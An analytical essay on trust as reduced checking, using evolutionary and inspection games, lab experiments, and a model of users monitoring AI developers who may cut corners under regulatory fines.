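The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harsh test because defecting always gives the higher payoff in the short run. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* extends the analysis to two more forgiving games, keeping R = 1 and P = 0 and varying the other two payoffs. In the *Snowdrift* game, T is above 1 and S is above 0. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the *Stag Hunt*, T is below 1 and S is below 0. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and the only reason for either to chase a hare instead is fear that the other will.

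Trust after a good record is common in all three games, but it raises cooperation substantially only where T, the temptation to defect, is high. In the Stag Hunt, it adds almost nothing when nobody makes mistakes. Conditional players help start cooperation there, but players who always cooperate can then take over without losing payoff to checks, since no partner gains by cheating them.

When users don't check and the fine is larger than the cost of compliance, the market between users and developers resembles a Stag Hunt, with safe use and no use both stable. When the fine is smaller, developers gain by cutting corners even if everyone adopts, which is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the analogy holds, a habit of checking and then trusting should matter most where fines are weak.

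Now suppose each player has a 2% chance of defecting by mistake in each round. Two tit-for-tat players will go about 25 rounds on average before one of them makes a mistake, which sets off retaliation that can last for the rest of the relationship. Trusters miss any mistake made in a round they don't check. If two trusters have passed the threshold and each checks with probability p = 0.25, they will go about 100 rounds on average before either catches the other's mistake.

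In the simulations, trust increases cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma most when the error rate is around 2% to 3%. When players make errors, trust also increases cooperation in the Stag Hunt. As the error rate rises, players who always defect replace some of the trusters, but trusters are still a considerable part of the population at an error rate of 5%.

A player who checks less often overlooks both slips and exploitation, so the best p depends on which is more common. Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 increases cooperation in the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games but reduces it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model may exaggerate the harm done by a noticed mistake, because players in it cannot regain lost trust. Real partners can apologise and start again, although an exploiter could do that too.

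### Paying for information in the laboratory

The social theorist Jon Elster proposed in 2007 that to trust someone is to decide first to deal with them and then not to monitor them. Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, built an experiment around the second decision. They paired 152 students at Heidelberg for twelve rounds. In each round, an investor could opt out, which gave both players 15 tokens, or invest. If she invested, the other player, the trustee, could share the proceeds, which gave her 30 tokens and him 25, or keep most of them, which gave her 5 and him 50. Some investors learned automatically what the trustee had done. Others could ask for free, and a third group had to pay 5 tokens to find out, one third of their gain from a successful round. The trustee never learned whether the investor had looked.

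Charging investors for information made them check outcomes less often but didn't reduce investment. They invested in 64% of rounds when they learned the outcome automatically, 69% when they could ask for free and 71% when they had to pay, and the differences were well within chance. They checked all 233 of their investments when asking was free, but only 119 of 254 (47%) when it cost 5 tokens, mostly in the early rounds. After the fifth round, they more often chose not to check.

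Almost half of the paying investors behaved much like players who trust after a good record. They checked once or twice, moved to occasional checks if the trustee had shared, and opted out if a later check caught him cheating. Over twelve rounds, θ = 3 and p = 0.25 would imply checks in 44% of rounds, which is close to the observed figure, though nobody chose those settings to match human behavior. Among the other investors, one never invested, one invested in all twelve rounds without checking, and another became confident in her partner but still spent 55 tokens on monitoring him.

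Some trustees took advantage of the reduced monitoring. When checks were paid, the investors' share of the joint earnings fell from 47% in the first six rounds to 39% in the last six, and to 27% in the eleventh. When checks were free, it fell only from 48% to 45%. In the paid condition, trustees who cheated estimated a 47% chance, on average, that the investor was watching, while those who shared estimated 68%. So ordinary students can work out for themselves, in about half an hour and without knowing anyone's θ, how to defect once they are trusted. Total earnings did not fall, because a trustee who keeps the money only transfers it from the investor.

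Goeschl and Jarke also ran a version in which each pair met for only two rounds. In that version, investors who had to pay to check did so 72% of the time. This fits the model's prediction that longer relationships favour trust.

*Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017), the published version of the study, reports a result that does not fit the evolutionary model. It added a condition in which investors could not observe the trustee at all, and the pairs still realised almost half of the available gains. In the model, removing all checking leaves only players who always cooperate and players who always defect, and the defectors win. Many people evidently share without anyone watching, at least when the stakes are as low as three cents a token.

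Another experiment charged participants to see a stranger's past record rather than a partner's latest move. In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) repeatedly gave 37 participants €6 to keep or invest, each time with a new trustee. Before deciding, participants could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the trustee had shared with an earlier investor. They turned over fewer tiles when each cost 5 cents, but the charge had no detectable effect on how readily they invested.

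Ma and colleagues also compared four models of how people in the experiment decide when to stop monitoring. In the worst-fitting model, people stop when the difference between the numbers of good and bad outcomes reaches a fixed bound, which is essentially how θ works. In the best-fitting model, they stop once their uncertainty about the trustee falls to a level they can tolerate. The first rule gives a partner with ten good rounds and seven bad ones the same score as a partner with three good rounds and no bad ones. Someone following the second rule would by then be fairly sure that the first partner is not very reliable. The choice of rule hardly matters in a model without mistakes, because a partner's early record is rarely mixed, but it could matter a good deal for AI systems that are usually but not always right.

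### Other reasons to stop checking

People also stop checking for reasons unrelated to a good record, most obviously the price of a check. In Goeschl and Jarke's experiment, investors checked everything when checks were free and less than half when each check cost five tokens, though their average beliefs about the trustees were practically the same. Someone who measured trust by counting checks would wrongly conclude that the charge had made people much more trusting. The count is a better measure of trust when the price stays the same. Among investors who all had to pay, those with more confidence in their partner were more likely to invest without checking.

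Politeness can reduce monitoring, as price does. Ma and colleagues told participants in some trials that the trustee would learn how many tiles they had turned. Participants turned fewer tiles in those trials, most clearly when the tiles were free. The most common belief among them was that a trustee who knew about the checking would be less likely to share. A company may not audit a long-standing supplier for the same reason. It is less likely to worry about offending a customs agent, though it might worry about offending the developer.

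Resignation is harder to detect. Suppose the freight company has found mistakes in half of its forms but has no other way of filing them. It stops checking, because a check is worth paying for only if the result could change what the company does. The definition excludes this case because the agent's record is bad, but a researcher with only the recent logs would see a company that uses the agent every week and never checks it.

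Some users don't know there is anything to check. Ferrario and colleagues argue that most people who use products containing AI either are unaware of it or have no real alternative. The unaware users have not reduced their monitoring, since they never started. On Ferrario's account, however, all reliance involves some trust, and people can rely on things without being aware of it. He limits his theory to reliance in pursuit of a goal, which may or may not rule out someone who only wanted to book a flight and never knew that a model had chosen the options.

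Finally, the company may stop checking because someone else, such as its insurer or a public inspector, is doing it. Its confidence then depends on that party as much as on the developer, which a log of the company's own checks would not show.

An experiment could separate most of these cases by changing one thing at a time. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* proposes giving people advice from an AI system, letting them pay to verify it, and varying how often the system is right. If the system makes a visible mistake while the price of verification stays the same, a truster should go back to checking every answer. Someone who has given up will carry on as before, and someone who relied on an inspector will question the inspector's work.

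## A repeated game between users who check and developers who may cut corners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cheat the other, but between the freight company and its developer, only the developer can cut corners. The company chooses whether to use the agent and whether to check it. Bashir and colleagues apply the idea of trust as reduced checking to this lopsided relationship in *Trust as Monitoring* (2026), the March version of the paper they later retitled *Trust or Check?*. Regulators make no choices in the model, which represents them by the fine v.

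### Five kinds of user, two kinds of developer

Users choose among five strategies:

- **Always adopt:** use the system in every round and never check.
- **Never adopt:** stay away and never check.
- **Tit-for-tat:** adopt first, check every round, and adopt again only if the last round was safe.
- **Trust after a good record:** play tit-for-tat until three safe rounds in a row, then keep adopting and check a quarter of the time.
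- **Distrust after a bad record:** play tit-for-tat until three unsafe rounds in a row, then stay away and check a quarter of the time.

If the result of a check surprises a user who has relaxed, she goes back to tit-for-tat and starts counting again. Trust can therefore recover in this model, unlike in Han and colleagues' model. A user can check by reviewing the system's output or reading regulators' audits of it, so a company that has stopped using an agent can still find out whether its developer has improved.

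Developers either comply in every round or cut corners in every round. They never change their behaviour during a relationship.

The table gives average payoffs per round at the default values, with a fine of 0.1 and a checking cost of 0.1. A user who relaxes after three rounds checks in a share m of all rounds, where m = [θ + (r − θ)p]/r = (3 + 7 × 0.25)/10 = 0.475.

| User's strategy | User's payoff if developer complies | Developer's payoff if it complies | User's payoff if developer cuts corners | Developer's payoff if it cuts corners |
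|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | b_u = 4 | b_c − c = 3.5 | μb_u = −0.8 | b_c − v = 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | −c = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | b_u − ε = 3.9 | b_c − c = 3.5 | μb_u/r − ε = −0.18 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.39 |
| Trust after a good record | b_u − mε = 3.95 | b_c − c = 3.5 | μb_u/r − ε = −0.18 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.39 |
| Distrust after a bad record | b_u − ε = 3.9 | b_c − c = 3.5 | μb_u/r − mε = −0.13 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.39 |

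The top two rows show the game without checking. In the other three, a user who meets a careless developer adopts once, loses 0.8 and leaves, so her average loss over ten rounds is 0.08 per round.

The three checking strategies differ only in how often users check. With a compliant developer, a truster checks in about half of the rounds, while tit-for-tat and distrustful users check in all of them. With a careless developer, a tit-for-tat user checks ten times, nine of them after she has stopped using the product. A truster does the same, because she never gets the three safe rounds she needs before checking less. A distrustful user soon starts checking less often.

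### Losing the customer

A developer whose customers all check can make ten sales by complying or one by cutting corners. Complying is more profitable when b_c − c > (b_c − v)/r, which rearranges to

r > (b_c − v) / (b_c − c)

With a fine of 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9/3.5, or about 1.1, so the prospect of a single repeat order is enough. Removing the fine would raise the threshold only to 1.14. But a fine of 0.1 is useless when nobody checks.

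Bashir and colleagues write the same condition the other way round. Among users who check, cutting corners spreads if

b_c(1 − r) + rc > v

They say that longer relationships make compliance harder to sustain without sufficient penalties. Their inequality implies the opposite, because its left-hand side, b_c − r(b_c − c), falls by 3.5 with every extra round and reaches −31 by the tenth. Longer relationships would make compliance harder to sustain only if complying cost a developer more than the developer earned from adoption.

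Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that the threat of losing customers works as a sanction only if the price is far enough above production costs, because a firm that makes almost nothing on future sales has little to lose. Under the default values, compliant developers have a wide margin, keeping 3.5 of every 4 they earn. If competition pushed b_c down to 0.6, they would keep only 0.1 per round, and compliance would be worthwhile only in a relationship of more than five rounds. At 0.54, the relationship would have to last more than eleven rounds, but the default is only ten.

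The sanction also depends on how quickly users find out that a developer has cut corners. In the model, every check reveals this immediately. Over ten rounds, a compliant developer earns 35, while a careless one earns 3.9 for each round it keeps the customer. Cutting corners therefore pays more only if the developer keeps the customer for at least nine rounds. Even if each check had only a one in forty chance of exposing a careless developer, compliance would still be about as profitable as cutting corners. But if a company discovers the harm through a customs penalty that arrives after its contract has ended, it has no business left to withdraw.

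Most markets contain a mixture of users. If a share x always adopt and a share s check, a developer's gain from complying is

vx + s[b_c − (b_c − v)/r] − c

or 0.1x + 3.61s − 0.5 with a fine of 0.1. Each user who checks puts 36 times as much pressure on the developer as one who simply adopts. If all the others always adopt, compliance is worthwhile once 11.4% of users check. If all the others stay away, the figure is 13.9%.

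### Which users will bother to check

Users who always adopt benefit from this pressure without paying for it. Whether anyone else will pay depends on the share of developers who comply. Averaging each user's payoffs over the two kinds of developer gives the most profitable strategy at each level of compliance:

| Cost of a check | Never adopt | Distrust after a bad record | Trust after a good record | Always adopt |
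|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 3% comply | 3% to 50% | 50% to 93% | Above 93% |
| 0.5 | Below 8% | 8% to 49% | At no level | Above 49% |
| 1 | Below 16% | 16% to 20% | At no level | Above 20% |

Tit-for-tat is missing because it is never the best choice. Its payoff is 0.525ε lower than a truster's with a compliant developer, and 0.525ε lower than a distrustful user's with a careless one, because of checks that the other user skips. It matches distrust with a compliant developer and trust with a careless one. Trust does better than distrust when more than half of developers comply.

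If checking reduces a user's payoff at all, a user who always adopts earns more against a compliant developer than one who uses any checking strategy. Bashir and colleagues infer from a positive ε that users naturally prefer basic monitoring, but in their payoff table a positive ε is a reason not to monitor.

Distrust can make checking worthwhile at higher costs. If tit-for-tat were the only way to check, no user would gain by checking once the cost reached 0.6. Trusting after a good record is sometimes the best strategy at costs up to about 0.49, and distrusting after a bad record is sometimes best at costs up to about 1.07. A distrustful user can try a doubtful market because she loses little before giving up on it.

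### A hundred users and a hundred developers

Bashir and colleagues simulate noisy copying between 100 users and 100 developers at fines of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They run the model with and without the two trust-based strategies and vary the cost of checking.

When checks cost less than about 0.2, trust and distrust are the most common user strategies. Tit-for-tat also persists, and the size of the fine has little effect on any of the three. At costs of 0.5 and 1, the checking strategies lose their advantage, and most users never adopt if the fine is low and always adopt if it is high. By the same formulas, when the fine is 1 and checking costs 0.5, the market spends about 80% of its time with compliant developers and users who never check.

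The simulations confirm that losing users can push developers to comply, as a fine would. With a fine of 0.1 and no checking, developers built unsafe systems and nobody used them about 99% of the time. With all five strategies available and a checking cost of 0.1, developers complied about 75% of the time.

Such a market recovers from disuse in two steps. First, checking has to spread among users while developers are still careless. A lone distrustful user loses only 0.13 per round by trying the market, and about one time in 200 her strategy spreads to all users by chance. Once users check, a single developer that starts to comply has a 27% chance of converting all the others, because only the compliant developer keeps its customers.

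Bashir and colleagues report that making the trust-based strategies available raises adoption at every cost of checking. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because users who experiment pick a strategy at random, and adding the trust-based ones changes the mix they pick from. The share of strategies that never adopt falls from one in three to one in five, while the share that involve checking rises from one in three to three in five.

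A fairer test would replace the two new strategies with two duplicates of tit-for-tat, which add nothing except length. With a fine of 0.1, the formulas give these shares of time in which developers cut corners and nobody adopts:

| Strategies available to users | Checks cost 0.1 | Checks cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never adopt, tit-for-tat | 62% | 96% |
| The same, plus two duplicates of tit-for-tat | 25% | 91% |
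| The same three, plus trust and distrust | 21% | 80% |

The duplicates account for about nine-tenths of the improvement when the cost of checking is low, but about a third when it is 0.5, so the trust-based strategies have a real effect at the higher cost.

Most of that effect comes from distrust. Replacing one of the duplicates with distrust after a bad record lowers the share from 91% to 83%, while replacing it with trust after a good record lowers the share only to 88%. At this cost, a lone distrustful user in an abandoned market has about a 1 in 700 chance of spreading her strategy to everyone, compared with 1 in 5,500 for a tit-for-tat user.

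Bashir and colleagues also try μ = 0.2, so that unsafe systems still help users. As in the game without checking, most users adopt and compliance depends on a strong fine, whether or not the trust-based strategies are available. Users have little reason to check, because leaving a careless developer after the first round cuts a user's payoff from 0.8 per round to 0.08, minus the cost of her checks.

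### Users who learn for themselves

A company may rely on its own experience instead of copying a competitor. To represent this, Bashir and colleagues use Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error. Each user and each developer keeps a running estimate of each strategy's payoff. In 95% of games they play the strategy with the highest estimate, and in the other 5% pick one at random. After each game, they move the estimate for the strategy they used a twentieth of the way towards the payoff they received.

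With a fine of 0.1 and free checks, developers comply and users split evenly among the four strategies that involve adopting, each of which earns 4. When checks cost 1, more learners choose to always adopt, but the share who trust after a good record stays the same and developers still comply, whereas compliance collapses at that cost under the replicator equation. Among learners, trusters become rarer and more developers cut corners at a cost of 1.5. At a cost of 2, tit-for-tat and trust after a good record die out, developers cut corners and users don't adopt.

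In the revised paper's 50 runs, the outcome also depends on how fast agents learn and how much they experiment. When agents experiment often, 56% of developers still comply when checks cost 2.

Learners tolerate high checking costs partly because they cannot see what others save by not checking. Suppose that a check costs 1 and a truster earns about 3.5 per round from compliant developers. A user who copies others can switch after meeting one user who never checks and earns 4, but a learner has to discover the higher payoff herself. If her estimates start at zero, she has to play the always-adopt strategy 42 times before its estimated payoff exceeds that of trust. She tries it by chance in only 1% of games, so this takes about 4,200 games.

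Experimentation also keeps some users checking after it has stopped being worthwhile. Three of the five user strategies involve checking, so if users experiment 5% of the time, about 3% of them check by accident. This is well short of the 11% to 14% that makes compliance profitable. If they experiment about 23% of the time, these accidental checks are enough to make compliance profitable, even when all the other users stay away. The simulations of copying have no such minimum level of checking, because in them each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

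That assumption can matter even when people rarely experiment. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* studies a different game with 50 players. It found that cooperation, and even the ranking of the social norms it compared, changed once players experimented more than about once in 500 updates.

The 56% figure probably overstates how well checking works. Developers experiment too, and half of their random choices are to comply, so a high rate of experimentation produces some compliance even without pressure from users. A freight company is also unlikely to choose its customs software at random nearly a quarter of the time.

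### What checking can change

Letting users check developers adds no stable state to the game. In the only safe stable state, every user always adopts without checking. A truster in that state loses 0.475ε per round by checking developers who are already safe, so users who never check replace trusters. After that, only the fine deters developers from cutting corners.

Bashir and colleagues attribute the state in which safe systems are widely used to strong penalties and checks that users can manage at least occasionally. But that state is stable exactly when v > c, regardless of ε. They also call it essential that users not trust AI systems fully, although every user in their safe state trusts them fully.

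Their advice makes more sense as a way to reach that state. With a fine of 1 and no checking, a market with 30% adoption and 10% compliance collapses. Suppose instead that another 10% of users, who would otherwise have stayed away, adopt and become distrustful after a bad record, with a checking cost of 0.1. The developers' gain from complying rises from −0.2 to 0.17. Compliance then increases, and the distrustful users do well while the adopters who don't check still have negative payoffs. The market ends in safe use, and the distrustful users eventually stop checking.

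Bashir and colleagues recommend standardised documentation and accessible audits because they make checking easier. These measures could therefore help a young or damaged market a great deal, but a mature market would still need the fine. When the fine is below the cost of compliance, checking can keep developers honest for a time, but each user gains by leaving it to the others, so compliance may rise and fall instead of settling.

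### The developer who waits

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all users as alike and all developers as alike, represents regulators only as a fine, and includes only a few strategies. They suggest adding competing developers and jurisdictions, regulators who make choices, and rules of trust based on evidence about real people.

The short list of strategies bears most directly on whether trust helps. Han and colleagues' game included players who defect once trusted, but the game between users and developers has no such strategy. A real developer could do this by thoroughly testing the first version of its customs agent and then releasing updates without repeating the tests.

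Without such a developer, trust adds no risk. The developer's payoffs in the table don't depend on how often a truster checks after relaxing, because a careless developer never earns her trust and a compliant one never abuses it. A truster could reduce p from 0.25 to zero and only save money. The choice of developers therefore guarantees, without any simulation, that trust after a good record does at least as well as tit-for-tat.

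Suppose a third kind of developer, the exploiter, complies for three rounds and then cuts corners, with a fine of 0.1. A tit-for-tat user catches it in the fourth round and leaves. If each check lowers her payoff by 0.1, she averages 1.02 per round. A truster who checks a quarter of the time has about 3.5 unsafe rounds on average and earns 0.86 per round. If the remaining developers comply, tit-for-tat becomes the better strategy once about a quarter of developers are exploiters.

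An exploiter averages 2.40 per round against a truster, less than the 3.5 it would earn by complying, because it loses a valuable customer when she finds out. In this respect, developers with large margins are safer partners than players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But exploiting earns 3.78 against users who never check, so it becomes more profitable than complying when enough of them are mixed in with the trusters.

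The share of trusters needed to keep compliance the most profitable choice, if all other users always adopt, is as follows:

| How often trusters check after relaxing | Without exploiters | With exploiters possible |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of rounds | 11% | 20% |
| 4% of rounds | 11% | 91% |

If trusters check in fewer than about 3.6% of rounds, exploiting is more profitable than complying, even when every user is a truster. The omission therefore makes a modest difference if users stay fairly careful, but a very large one if they don't.

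A fine above the cost of compliance removes the problem, because cutting corners then earns less per round than complying, even when nobody notices. The missing strategy therefore matters when the fine is too low and users' checks have to make up the difference. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* proposes an extension that would include this strategy by adding a separate population of AI agents, which can monitor at lower cost than people and predict when their human partners will trust them.

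Economic theory gives some reason to expect such developers. Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011) analyses a long-lived firm whose customers each deal with it briefly and must pay to see its past behaviour. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its earlier misconduct lies further back than any customer will pay to look, then exploits the customers who trust it. In the working-paper version, every equilibrium has this pattern, and the firm rebuilds its reputation after each round of exploitation.

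## Why monitoring and compliance can rise and fall in cycles

Liu's opportunistic firm plans its cycle of good and bad behaviour. A whole market can go through a similar cycle without anyone planning it, as in the earlier example of buyers who check and sellers who cheat. Once developers test their agents properly, freight companies stop finding mistakes and give up reviewing their forms. Developers then skip the tests, and mistakes build up until reviewing the forms is worthwhile again.

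### The inspection game

In what game theorists call an *inspection game*, one side wants to check only if the other is cheating, and the other wants to cheat only if nobody is checking. The game between users and developers contains one whenever the fine v is below the cost of compliance c.

The simplest version gives users two choices, always adopting and tit-for-tat. With a fine of 0.1 and a checking cost of 0.1, the payoffs create these incentives:

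- If the developer complies, a user loses 0.1 by checking.
- If the developer cuts corners, a user gains 0.62 by checking, because she leaves after one bad round instead of staying for ten.
- If the user checks, a developer gains 3.11 by complying, because it keeps the customer.
- If the user doesn't check, a developer gains 0.4 by cutting corners.

If all users act alike and all developers act alike, one side would do better to change. The two sides balance only when some users check on developers and some developers comply, in proportions that leave nobody with a reason to switch.

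Let s be the share of users who check, with the rest always adopting. A developer's gain from complying is

v − c + s(b_c − v)(1 − 1/r)

which is zero when

s = r(c − v) / ((r − 1)(b_c − v))

At the default values this is 4/35.1, the threshold of about 11% found earlier. A user's gain from checking is

(1 − α)|μ|b_u(1 − 1/r) − ε

which is zero when the share of compliant developers is

α = 1 − ε / (|μ|b_u(1 − 1/r))

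The denominator is 0.72, so 86% of developers comply when a check costs 0.1, and 31% comply when it costs 0.5. Above a cost of 0.72, nobody gains by playing tit-for-tat, and the inspection game disappears.

As is typical of inspection games, the share of users who check depends mostly on what developers earn, and the share of developers who comply depends only on what users earn. If compliance rose above 86%, users would stop checking, regardless of how much developers could gain from cheating.

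The formula for α also implies that developers comply more often when unsafe products are more harmful. If an unsafe agent did five times as much damage, users would keep checking until 97% of developers complied. A user who never checks would still suffer average damage of 0.11 per round, because accidents would be rarer but proportionately worse.

### Around the loop

Under the replicator equation, the two shares change as follows when a check costs 0.1:

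ds/dt = s(1 − s)(0.72(1 − α) − 0.1)

dα/dt = α(1 − α)(3.51s − 0.4)

Suppose 20% of users check and 86% of developers comply. That is more than enough checking to make compliance profitable, so compliance rises and fewer users check. Compliance peaks at 97%, when the share of users who check has fallen to 11%. Compliance then declines, but checking also keeps falling, because it is unprofitable until compliance is back down to 86%. By then only 5.5% of users check. Compliance drops to 63% before enough users check again to stop the fall. Both shares then rise until 20% of users check and 86% of developers comply, and the cycle repeats.

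The market returns exactly to its starting point. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the quantity

α^0.62 × (1 − α)^0.1 × s^0.4 × (1 − s)^3.11

never changes as the market moves. It has a single peak, at the balanced mixture, and falls to zero at the edges of the map. A market therefore moves around the peak like a walker who stays at the same height on a hill, and such a path closes on itself.

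Over a full loop, whether wide or narrow, the average shares equal those at the balanced mixture. The equation for checking implies that the logarithm of s/(1 − s) changes at a rate of 0.72(1 − α) − 0.1. Because s returns to its starting value, these changes add up to zero over the loop, so α must average 1 − 0.1/0.72, or 86%. The same argument applied to the other equation gives an average of 11% for checking.

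A single measurement of compliance could show 97% or 63%, and neither figure would be a good guide to the next year. The direction of change could also mislead, because users are already losing interest in checking by the time compliance peaks.

The model is less realistic when the cycles are wide. If half of users check and half of developers comply at the start, compliance swings between 7% and almost 100%, and the share of users who check falls as low as 0.14%. In a market of a hundred users, that is less than one person, so compliance can't recover until someone happens to try checking. And when only 7% of developers comply, adopting without checking leaves users worse off than not adopting, so those who can leave the market will leave.

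### A few checkers protect everyone

At the balanced mixture, monitoring by 11% of users keeps most developers compliant, which also benefits the other 89%. Economists call people who benefit without contributing *free riders*, and here free riding starts the decline in compliance.

Users end up worse off when they skip checks to save money. At the mixture, they average 3.33 per round whether or not they check. If 12% of users had to check in every round, perhaps because their insurers required it, developers would always earn more by complying, and eventually all of them would comply. Users who didn't check would then earn 4 per round, and those who did would earn 3.9. Spread over all users, the checks would cost 0.012 per user.

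Even the checkers would be better off than before, by 0.57 per round. But each would gain more by leaving the checking to someone else, so the arrangement needs a contract or a law to sustain it. A group of large customers could gain by signing such a contract even if no other user contributed.

### When a higher fine changes nothing

A regulator worried about the 14% of developers who cut corners might raise the fine. As long as it stays below the cost of compliance, the result is disappointing:

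| Fine | Users who check, on average | Developers who comply, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 11.4% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 6.0% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 86% |
| 0.6 | None | 100% |

The fine v doesn't appear in the formula for α. With a higher fine, fewer checkers are enough to keep developers indifferent, so users check less until only that many are left. Users still average 3.33 per round and developers 3.5.

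If the fine rose from 0.1 to 0.3 in a market at the balanced mixture, complying would immediately earn a developer 0.18 more than cutting corners, and compliance would climb. Anyone evaluating the policy in the first few months would credit the fine. But users would then monitor less, compliance would fall below its old level, and the market would begin to cycle around the new mixture.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about speeding drivers and the police in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989). Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by looking up the chance of rain, because the weather doesn't react to her plans. A driver in a hurry can't treat the police that way, because officers prefer to patrol when people speed and to do something else when they don't. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking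 opponent as part of nature, as Crusoe did until he found a footprint on the beach.

In Tsebelis's model, the share of drivers who speed depends on what police officers lose by patrolling when nobody speeds and what they gain by patrolling when people do. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. For users of AI, the loss is the cost of a check, ε, and the gain is 0.72 − ε, which gives the 14% of developers who cut corners when ε is 0.1. A heavier penalty reduces patrols and leaves speeding unchanged. Tsebelis shows that rewards for obeying the law fail for the same reason, so a subsidy for compliant developers would do no better than a fine unless the two together covered the cost of compliance.

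*Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) concludes that a government that wants less crime has to change the payoffs of the police. For AI, this means changing the payoffs of users who check. Cutting the cost of a check from 0.5 to 0.1 raises average compliance from 31% to 86%. A reward also raises compliance. If a check costs 0.5 and a public fund pays 4, once, to any user whose check exposes a careless developer, the reward is worth 0.4 per round over ten rounds, and average compliance rises from 31% to 55%. The reward leaves the average amount of checking at 11%, because developers' payoffs determine that amount.

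Drivers pay a penalty only if the police catch them, so without patrols even a huge penalty deters nobody. In the game between users and developers, however, the developer of an unsafe system that is in use pays the fine whether or not the user checks. The inspection game and its paradox therefore apply only when the fine is below c.

But if a developer pays a fine only when a user catches and reports a violation, no fine is large enough to stop the cycles. With a fine of 100, 25 times what the developer earns from a customer in a round, 3.7% of users would check on average, and compliance would still average 86%.

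### Replies to the paradox

Several critics tried to show that Tsebelis's result, that penalties change what the police do and not how much crime there is, came from an oversimplified model. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his attack on policy analysis that ignores strategic opponents had "weathered the storm of commentaries". In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis found the same result in two richer models, one in which neither side knows everything about the other and one with more than two options. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt the game using findings from criminal justice research, mostly British, and found instead that harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than crime prevention that rewards people for obeying the law.

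The paradox depends on the assumption that the penalty does not affect the inspector's payoff. If a user who exposes a careless developer receives part of the fine, a higher fine makes checking more attractive, and average compliance rises. This works like the public reward, except that the developer pays for it.

*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) studied an inspection game in which the standard theory predicts that fines reduce cheating and that bonuses for good behaviour increase it. These predictions make sense if the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because fines then give it a reason to inspect, while bonuses make it reluctant to discover that someone has complied. In the experiment, fines deterred non-compliance. This supports fines in general, but the theory predicted it too, so it doesn't test the paradoxical claim that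 bonuses increase cheating.

### Testing the paradox in the laboratory

A proper test holds the inspector's rewards fixed and changes only the punishment. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design to do this. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes two experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig.

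Participants first earned money by answering quiz questions. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case she gained 5 points and her victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could spend 5 points to find out whether she had stolen, with a reward of 10 if she had. A caught thief lost 6 points in the low-punishment rounds and 25 in the high-punishment rounds. One experiment had 15 rounds of low punishment followed by 15 of high punishment, and the other reversed the order.

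The theory predicts that half of the potential thieves steal at either level of punishment, since 5/10 is the crime rate at which inspecting just pays for itself. The inspection rate should fall from 5/6 to 5/25. The observed ranges in this table cover the middle half of the rounds:

| | Low punishment | High punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, experiment 1 | 54–66% | 33–46% |
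| Theft, experiment 2 | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, experiment 1 | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, experiment 2 | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when punishment rose, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, by more than inspection did. Participants often did not play their best responses. At the inspection rates in experiment 1, stealing under high punishment lost a thief about 4 points on average, yet over a third of potential thieves still stole.

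Rauhut and Junker explain the results with simulated players who remember how often others have stolen or inspected and choose whatever would have had the highest payoff against that average. Without randomness, theft and inspection oscillate, and their averages come close to the theoretical predictions. Adding randomness to the decisions quickly dampens the oscillations and makes punishment effective. For example, a thief who has no idea how likely she is to be caught might guess a probability at random between 0 and 1. Under low punishment, stealing looks profitable if her guess is below 5/6, so she steals 83% of the time. Under high punishment, her guess has to be below 5/25, so she steals 20% of the time. She responds only to her own payoffs, as in the simple theory of deterrence.

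The simulation matches the participants best when about half the weight in each decision is random. That much randomness may reflect other things, such as a dislike of stealing or slow learning. Fifteen rounds may also have been too few for inspectors to finish easing off. If so, the experiments recorded the early success of a higher punishment but not what would have followed.

AI developers probably think harder about fines than experiment participants playing for a few euros do. But developers have less information about monitoring, because participants learned after every round whether an inspector had looked, while a developer can rarely tell which of its customers review its work. A developer that has to guess how closely users are watching will consider the size of the fine. So a fine somewhat below the cost of compliance will probably have some effect in practice, though users are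 likely to undo part of it by checking less.

### Checkers who learn to trust

The calculation so far treats every checker as a tit-for-tat player who checks in all ten rounds. If checkers trust after a good record instead, they check a compliant developer in only 47.5% of rounds. The user's gain from checking is then

(1 − α)(0.72 − ε) − 0.475εα

and average compliance is the value of α at which this is zero:

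α = (0.72 − ε) / (0.72 − 0.525ε)

The same method works for users who distrust after a bad record. The averages are as follows:

| Type of checker | Checks cost 0.1 | Checks cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 86% comply | 31% comply |
| Distrust after a bad record | 87% | 49% |
| Trust after a good record | 93% | 48% |

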